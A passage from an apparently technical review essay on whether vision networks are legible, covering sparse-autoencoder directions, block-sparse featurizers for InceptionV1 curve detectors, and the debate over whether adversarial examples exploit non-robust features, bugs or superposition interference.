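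People also did better on directions from deeper layers (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 in the two networks), while the trend for neurons wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. If deeper layers mix more features, one would expect directions to help most there. People found ResNet-50 easier to read than VGG-16 only when they judged directions rather than neurons.

Colin and colleagues checked whether the chosen directions affect the network's output. They multiplied each unit's activity by the gradient of the class score, which estimates how much the score depends on that unit. Directions had about as much influence as neurons in ResNet-50 and slightly more in VGG-16, so the improvement didn't come from choosing clear directions that have little effect on the output.

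But the procedure favours directions over neurons because it selects the most common theme in a mixed set. If a neuron's top 300 photographs included 180 cat faces and 120 car fronts, the factorisation could return a cat-face direction. People would find that direction easier than the neuron, but nobody would have been tested on the cars. To show that the neuron splits into legible parts, the experiment would have to include the other nine directions and check how much of the neuron's activity the directions explain together. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested directions fitted to one neuron's favourite images, not to the layer's activity as a whole.

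Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar result in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They found directions by clustering activity and scored them with an automated version of the choice task. The directions were more interpretable than individual units, both in artificial networks and in recordings of 159 neurons from a face area of the macaque brain. The basic finding is more believable because two different ways of choosing directions support it, though both studies judged interpretability by whether the strongest examples look alike.

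### One curve structure or many detectors

Gorton's dictionary filled the gaps between the curve neurons by adding more curve detectors. It is unclear how many there really are, because orientation is continuous and a larger dictionary could divide the circle into 20 or 50 slices.

In June 2026, *Structuring Sparsity* described a different tool, the block-sparse featurizer, which replaces single directions with blocks of directions. For an activation $x$, it looks for the code $z$ that minimises

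$$\tfrac12\Big\|x - \sum_g z_g D_g\Big\|^2 + \lambda\,\#\{g : z_g \neq 0\}$$

where $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ says where the activation lies within the space they span. The penalty counts active blocks and ignores how many directions each one uses. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly something is present, and its direction indicates which variety is present, such as a curve at 30 degrees or one at 40.

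The researchers trained this tool on InceptionV1 with blocks of 16 dimensions and tested it with drawn curves. One block was active at every orientation, and its contribution traced a closed loop through activation space as a curve rotated through a full circle. In this interpretation, the neurons and Gorton's directions each cover short stretches of the loop.

To describe the loop's shape, they split it into waves, or Fourier modes:

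$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{k\ge1}\big(u_k\cos k\theta + v_k\sin k\theta\big)$$

The first mode goes through one cycle as the curve rotates 360 degrees. The second goes through two, so it doesn't distinguish an arch from a bowl. The third goes through three, repeating every 120 degrees. The first three modes carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in the block's response to the drawn curves, whereas a plain circle would have required only the first.

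Any loop can be written as a sum of waves, so the researchers checked that the later modes weren't noise. They fed the same block an artificial signal made of only the first mode and random noise of matching strength, and almost nothing appeared in the second and third modes.

That rules out noise, but not separate detectors. A row of neurons with bell-shaped responses also produces higher modes, because a narrow bump contains higher-frequency waves than a broad one. If every neuron has the same bell-shaped response, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in radians, mode $k$'s share is proportional to $e^{-k^2\sigma^2}$. The last row of this table uses this formula with $\sigma$ equal to 20 degrees.

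| Share of variance | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Part reproduced by the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First mode plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Separate bell-shaped detectors (calculated) | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

The calculated row is close to the network's raw response. The modes are real, but ten ordinary curve detectors would produce roughly the same ones, so they don't distinguish one continuous structure from a family of separate neurons. The block's size doesn't distinguish them either, because ten neurons span at most ten dimensions and the whole family would fit in a block of 16.

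The better argument for blocks is that they make activity shorter to describe. If 8 of 4,096 blocks are active, identifying them takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, listing all 24 active directions separately takes about 247 bits. The shorter description is useful only if the directions in a block belong together. *Structuring Sparsity* reports that they do in DINOv3, where blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest total description even after counting the activity left unexplained. That comparison didn't include InceptionV1.

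The description of neuron 379 still holds, since a person can say which curves excite it and predict its response to a new drawing. But these findings weaken the claim in *Zoom In* that such a feature is a fundamental unit. The same activity can be described as ten neurons, a larger number of autoencoder directions or one block, and each description is legible. Elhage and colleagues had suggested defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. This definition doesn't fix the number of curve features, because a larger network could keep dividing the circle of orientations more finely.

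Still, the ten neurons aren't artefacts in the way the autoencoder's slices may be. InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, and later layers have separate weights for each. Someone tracing a circuit therefore has good reason to keep using the neurons, while someone studying what the layer represents may prefer the block.

The continuous account offers another explanation for Gorton's leftover direction. *Structuring Sparsity* links neurons whose response repeats every 180 degrees to the second mode. If the double curve neuron's two orientations are roughly opposite, the third direction could be a real part of the curve structure, and the heavier penalty may have suppressed it. Comparing that direction with the second mode would show whether this explanation is correct.

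### How much activity the dictionaries miss

Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov reports how much of InceptionV1's activity the autoencoders reproduce. The usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar x\|^2}$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\bar x$ the average activation. For the six vision transformers in the *where* and *what* tasks, it ranged from 71% to 90%.

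How much the missing part matters depends on what the activations are used for. *Structuring Sparsity* rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Image classification and region labelling hardly suffered until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation needed an $R^2$ of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

An autoencoder with an $R^2$ of 0.8 may still not be good enough to explain classification, because it can omit a rare or weak feature completely, whereas rounding spreads small errors over everything. Losing a feature that accounts for 0.1% of the variance lowers $R^2$ by only 0.001, even if one class depends on that feature. A stricter test would put the reconstruction back into the network and measure the accuracy for each class.

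The training data make such omissions more likely. To save computing time, Gorton sampled image positions in proportion to how strongly they were active, and Bozoukov used only the ten strongest positions in each photograph. Both dictionaries therefore describe strong activity better than weak activity.

A more complete dictionary isn't necessarily more legible, either. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, using autoencoders trained on DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer. They adapted a score from research on language models:

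1. Divide photographs into a grid and have a model write a caption for each patch.
2. Show a language model the captions from five photographs that strongly activate a direction, along with the activation at each patch, and ask what the direction detects.
3. Give that description to a language model, which predicts the activation at each patch of ten other photographs, five of them strongly activating and five random.
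4. Take the correlation between the predicted and actual activations as the score.

This score closely follows the definition of legibility, because it requires a description to predict responses to new images. Its weakness is that those images leave out the middle of the range. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the standard measures, including reconstruction quality and sparsity, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. Sparsity and accurate reconstruction are therefore weak evidence that people can read an autoencoder's directions.

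### Would the method find legible parts anyway?

The most serious doubt about autoencoders is whether the legible structure they find comes from the network at all. In 1996 Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding, a forerunner of these tools, to natural images. *Structuring Sparsity* recounts that the algorithm recovered localised edge detectors like those in the primary visual cortex. No trained classifier was involved, so the legible features came from the statistics of the images and the sparsity constraint.

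An untrained network with random weights still passes on a good deal of information about the image, so an autoencoder might find edges, colour contrasts and perhaps even curves in it. Gorton, Bozoukov, and Colin and colleagues did not test this. Researchers could easily run the same code on an untrained network and use the score from Chiaburu and colleagues to compare its dictionary with the trained network's. If the untrained network's early layers did nearly as well, the autoencoder results for those layers would be poor evidence that training produces legible features. Dog-specific directions in mixed4d would be much stronger evidence, because random weights are unlikely to separate dogs from other furry animals.

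The tools can also impose a structure of their own. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical study of what such methods produce when they work perfectly, concludes that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". Separate entries for terriers and spaniels would then be weak evidence that the network treats the two kinds of dog as separate units. Block-sparse featurizers replace one such bias with another. *Structuring Sparsity* tested them on artificial data made by adding up points from circles, spheres and other shapes. They reproduced each shape with an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, against about 0.53 for an ordinary autoencoder, but the data followed the assumptions built into the featurizers. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun call a featurizer a hypothesis about how a model's representations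 are structured.

The same researchers also ran tests that the hypothesis could have failed. For DINOv3, they rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun and found a block whose strength followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because they had searched for a block that varied with the lighting, but the same block followed the light on objects as different as a rabbit and a teapot. In SDXL, an image generator, they changed the position within a block and got pretzels of different shapes. This is evidence that the generator uses the block, and example images alone could not have provided that evidence.

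These results bear on the claim that networks are "legible by default" only if that phrase allows for considerable help. *Zoom In* allowed for it by counting directions as well as neurons. But anyone can inspect a neuron directly, whereas a direction from a dictionary depends on a second network and on the size and penalty chosen for it. Different choices produce different directions. Finding legible directions shows that legible information can be recovered from the layer, but a further experiment is needed to show that the network relies on those directions.

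The car detector would be a good test case, because the right answer is partly known. The pure neuron in mixed4c shows where InceptionV1 has detected a car, and the weights show which dog neurons in mixed4d receive the signal. An autoencoder trained only on mixed4d should find a car direction that involves those dog neurons, and activation along it should rise and fall with the mixed4c neuron's on new photographs. Removing that direction should make the network worse at recognizing cars but barely affect how well it recognizes dogs.

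## Patterns that networks use and people cannot read

A dictionary of legible directions would be a poor guide to a network that based most of its decisions on patterns people can't interpret. Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions raters couldn't interpret mattered as much to a network's similarity structure as the ones they could, which hints at this problem. Adversarial examples provide more direct evidence. If a change too small for people to notice makes a network classify a cat as a deer, the network must be responding to something that people don't see. That could be a fault in one network or a pattern that does help identify what a photograph shows.

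### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many adversarial examples exploit real clues. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst possible small change $\delta$:

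$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a network predict the correct label, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it unreliable. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize the use of such features.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

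1. Train an ordinary classifier on the correctly labelled photographs.
2. Alter each training photograph slightly until this classifier assigns it to the next class on the list. A cat, for example, becomes a "deer".
3. Label the altered photograph with that next class.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on only these images and labels.
5. Test the new classifier on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

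The largest change allowed, if spread evenly across an image, would shift each colour value by about 2 of the 255 brightness steps. To a person, the altered cats still look like cats and every label looks wrong. Yet the new classifier correctly labelled 43.7% of the test photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

An altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat's ears and whiskers, but it also contains a faint pattern that the original classifier reads as a deer. The new classifier could therefore learn either that things that look like cats are called "deer" or that the faint pattern means "deer". When it sees a normal photograph of a deer, the visible features lead it to the wrong answer, because it learned to call things that look like deer "dogs". The faint pattern can lead it to the right answer only if normal photographs of deer contain that pattern too. A pattern that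 was merely a quirk of the original classifier would not help with normal photographs, so the faint patterns must occur in real photographs and correlate with the right classes.

Ilyas and colleagues also scored the new classifier against the shifted labels, which it would match by following the visible clues. It scored only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the faint clues. As a control, they altered the images using a network trained to resist small changes. The classifier trained on those images scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so wrong labels alone don't produce the effect.

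Accuracy was higher, at 63.3%, when they chose each new label at random, but this version is weaker evidence than the shifted one. Random labels are unrelated to the visible content, so even slightly strengthening a visible clue can help the new classifier. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random version but only 6.8% after training on the shifted version.

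Distill invited several researchers, including Goh, to comment on the work. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the main result.

### How much the patterns matter

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues searched for an image $x_r$ that a network represents in nearly the same way as a given photograph $x$:

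$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|$$

Here $g$ is the activity of the layer just before the class scores. The search began from an unrelated photograph. With an ordinary network, the result still looked mostly like that photograph, even though the network represented it like $x$. Repeating the search produced a whole training set, with each image given the label of its $x$. Another set was built the same way with a robust network.

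| Training method and images | Accuracy on normal photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Training to resist attacks, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training, images made with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary training, images made with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% |

The attacks in the last column change each colour value by about one brightness step on average. The robust network relies much less on such fragile patterns and still reached 90.8% accuracy, so they seem to add only four or five percentage points. But they have a much larger influence on the ordinary network, whose accuracy falls from 95.3% to 4.5% under an attack that leaves the visible content intact. An explanation based only on ears and fur might predict most of that network's decisions on normal photographs, but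 it would omit the fragile patterns that can override those features.

Patterns that people cannot read are also a problem for feature visualization. Ilyas and colleagues argued that pushing visualizations to look natural hides features that the network uses. Some of the fine patterns this removes may be real clues rather than noise. A clean picture can correctly show part of what excites a neuron but omit the part that an adversary would use.

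### Bugs and features

The relabelling experiment doesn't show that all adversarial examples exploit real patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made attacks that fooled one network $f$ while pushing ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, towards the correct answer. The attack minimises

$$L(f,\,x,\,y_{\text{wrong}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,\,x,\,y_{\text{true}})$$

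where $L$ is the error relative to the given label. These attacks succeeded against $f$ 99.3% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time. Standard attacks of the same size transferred to a new network 82.5% of the time.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. With standard attacks, the new classifier scored 33.2% on the true labels. With his own attacks, it scored 2.8% on the true labels and 70.8% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the visible clues. Networks therefore have faults that carry no information about real photographs, as well as fragile patterns that do. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed, and said they had never claimed that bugs could not cause adversarial examples, only that fixing the bugs would not remove the problem. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction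 and calls the uninformative faults "adversarial bugs".

Another objection is that the labels leak information, because a trained network produced them. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10 and kept only the 18,768 training photographs that it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs scored 49.7% on the normal test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that the labels leak what the first network learned about useful features. For example, if the first network labels a horse on grass a "frog", the second can learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs.

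This is a good reply, because the second network still has to succeed on real photographs. But a network can also learn from wrong labels by using a pattern that is easy to see, such as a green background, so the evidence for hidden patterns depends on how small the alterations were.

### Faint patterns that people might understand

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, but their experiments support only the weaker claim that people don't notice the patterns at the strength used. Nakkiran suggests that an attack might turn a dog into an "airplane" partly by making the picture slightly bluer, a change anyone could understand once it was pointed out. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small but informative parts of visible ones, such as a cat's whiskers. A unit can also be both legible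 and fragile, as curve detectors are, because tiny changes to a drawing can sharply alter their response.

Other fragile features may have no short description. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, studied features that are weighted sums of pixels. For weights $a$ and changes of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon$, robust usefulness is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(a^{\top}x)^2\big]}}$$

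The second term is large when a feature's weights are large relative to how much the feature varies across real images. Goh built one useful but fragile feature by adding together many fragile features that were each nearly useless. A person could inspect every feature in such a sum without finding one that explains why the sum is useful.

He built another by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. A person might fully understand the useful part. Such a mixture cannot explain the result of the shifted-label experiment, because an attack would change only the useless part, and the new classifier would learn to associate the unchanged useful part with the wrong class.

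*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just achieve high accuracy. A more direct test of legibility would be to amplify the patterns, show them to people, and ask them to predict the network's responses to new photographs.

### Texture and shape

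Networks can also rely on patterns that people see easily but wouldn't use themselves. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks and people on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet strongly favoured texture, unlike people. For an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%. All other classes, including every kind of cat, shared the remaining 0.1% or so.

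When the same architecture was trained on a stylized version of ImageNet, it learned to rely on shape instead of texture. The bias therefore depends on the training data, and results for a 2018 ImageNet classifier are a poor guide to current vision models, many of which are trained on much larger and more varied datasets. Those models need to be tested individually. CLIP, for example, can misclassify an object that has a written label attached to it, which shows that training on captions can introduce different shortcuts.

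A person can recognise elephant skin and predict what a detector for it will do, so texture bias isn't evidence that networks are illegible. It is a reason for caution about which features matter most, because curve and dog-head detectors could work exactly as described while texture still decided the final answer.

### Training networks to resist small changes

To make a network robust, developers train it on the worst small change to each image:

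$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that training a network to resist adversarial perturbations changes what it represents. Researchers can approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's activity, and can visualize its features by searching directly for images that strongly activate them. In an ordinary network such as InceptionV1, the same search produces noise unless researchers add constraints.

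Clearer pictures don't guarantee that people can predict a unit's behaviour much better. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine networks and found that people given photographs as references predicted unit behaviour about as well for a ResNet-50 trained this way as for the others.

If legible features require this kind of training, networks don't learn them by default. Ilyas and colleagues similarly concluded that developers who want robust and interpretable models must build human preferences into training. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the robust model was 4.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard one.

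The conclusion may apply less to early layers. In their replies to the Distill comments, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues measured how much a small change to an image could alter a layer's activity, compared with how much that activity usually differs between two images. The first few layers of ordinary VGG and AlexNet networks were almost as robust as those of a robust ResNet, but their later layers were less robust. The team didn't test InceptionV1, but its early layers, which supplied the best evidence of legible neurons, might be similarly robust.

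### Interference between legible features

Another account doesn't need unreadable features at all. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit the interference between features in superposition. If an attack changes feature $i$ by $\delta_i$, and that feature overlaps with a target feature by $\epsilon_i$, the target's reading changes by

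$$\sum_i \delta_i\,\epsilon_i \;\le\; \|\delta\|\,\sqrt{\sum_i \epsilon_i^2}$$

Suppose 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.05. The square root of the sum of their squared overlaps is 1, so an attack spread evenly over all 400 can move the target's reading as far as an attack of the same total size on the target itself. Each of the 400 features changes by only a twentieth of the attack's total size. Even if every feature were legible, the alteration would still look like noise, because the features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

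Elhage and colleagues found that toy models with more superposition are more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but hesitated to say how much this explained the vulnerability of real networks. Gorton and Lewis confirmed the link in networks that stored 100 features in 20 neurons, and found that training these networks to resist attacks reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network, so they tested only whether robustness reduces superposition, not the reverse. For a given number of active directions, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust versions of ResNet18 more accurately than that of an ordinary one. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition. They may be right, but a network that has stopped using many fragile patterns also has fewer features to store, so less superposition could be a by-product of robustness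 rather than its cause.

Strong attacks also raised the average number of active autoencoder directions in the last stage from 126 to 351. Interference would have this effect, but so might any activity unlike the autoencoder's training data. Random changes of the same size would be a useful comparison.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which they could calculate the true class after any change. When the network had a neuron for every class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer neurons, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction that interference predicts:

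$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Here $W_e$ maps inputs to neurons, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the original class and the wrong one. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network is linear and an attack that follows its gradient almost has to point in that direction. The disappearance of successful attacks is stronger evidence.

Stevinson and colleagues then made vision transformers pass everything through a narrow layer before choosing a class. If interference shapes an attack, the overlaps between class directions should predict its side effects on classes other than the original and the target. With two neurons for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but these networks classified poorly, with 58.7% accuracy. With ten neurons, the correlation was only 0.16, although the analysis still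 covered successful attacks. Interference in the last layer explains little when that layer has enough neurons, though interference in earlier layers could matter more. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

| Possible finding | Fragile but real patterns | Faults in one network | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new classifier learns the true classes from shifted labels | Yes | No | Yes, according to Gorton and Lewis |
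| Attacks transfer to other networks | Yes, if they learn the same patterns | No | Yes, if they arrange features alike |
| Giving every feature its own neuron removes the vulnerability | No | No clear prediction | Yes |
| Legible directions account for nearly all decisions | Not if people can't read the patterns | Possible | Possible |

The relabelling and transfer results show that faults in one network can't be the whole explanation, but they don't distinguish between the other two accounts. In the artificial task, attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the networks arranged their features in unrelated ways, and 98% of the time when the arrangements were nearly identical. Ilyas and colleagues had found that architectures that learned better from the shifted labels were also easier to fool with attacks made for the original network. Either shared fragile patterns or shared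 interference could produce that relationship.

Gorton and Lewis's explanation of the relabelling result is only a verbal argument so far. The artificial task would be a good place to test it, because a network with enough neurons resisted every attack on that task, which shows that classifying the data doesn't require fragile patterns. Researchers could attack a network with too few neurons, shift the labels, and train a new network on the result. If the new network learned the true classes, interference alone could explain what happened on CIFAR-10. If it learned only the shifted labels, that would strengthen the case that the CIFAR-10 photographs themselves contain fragile patterns.
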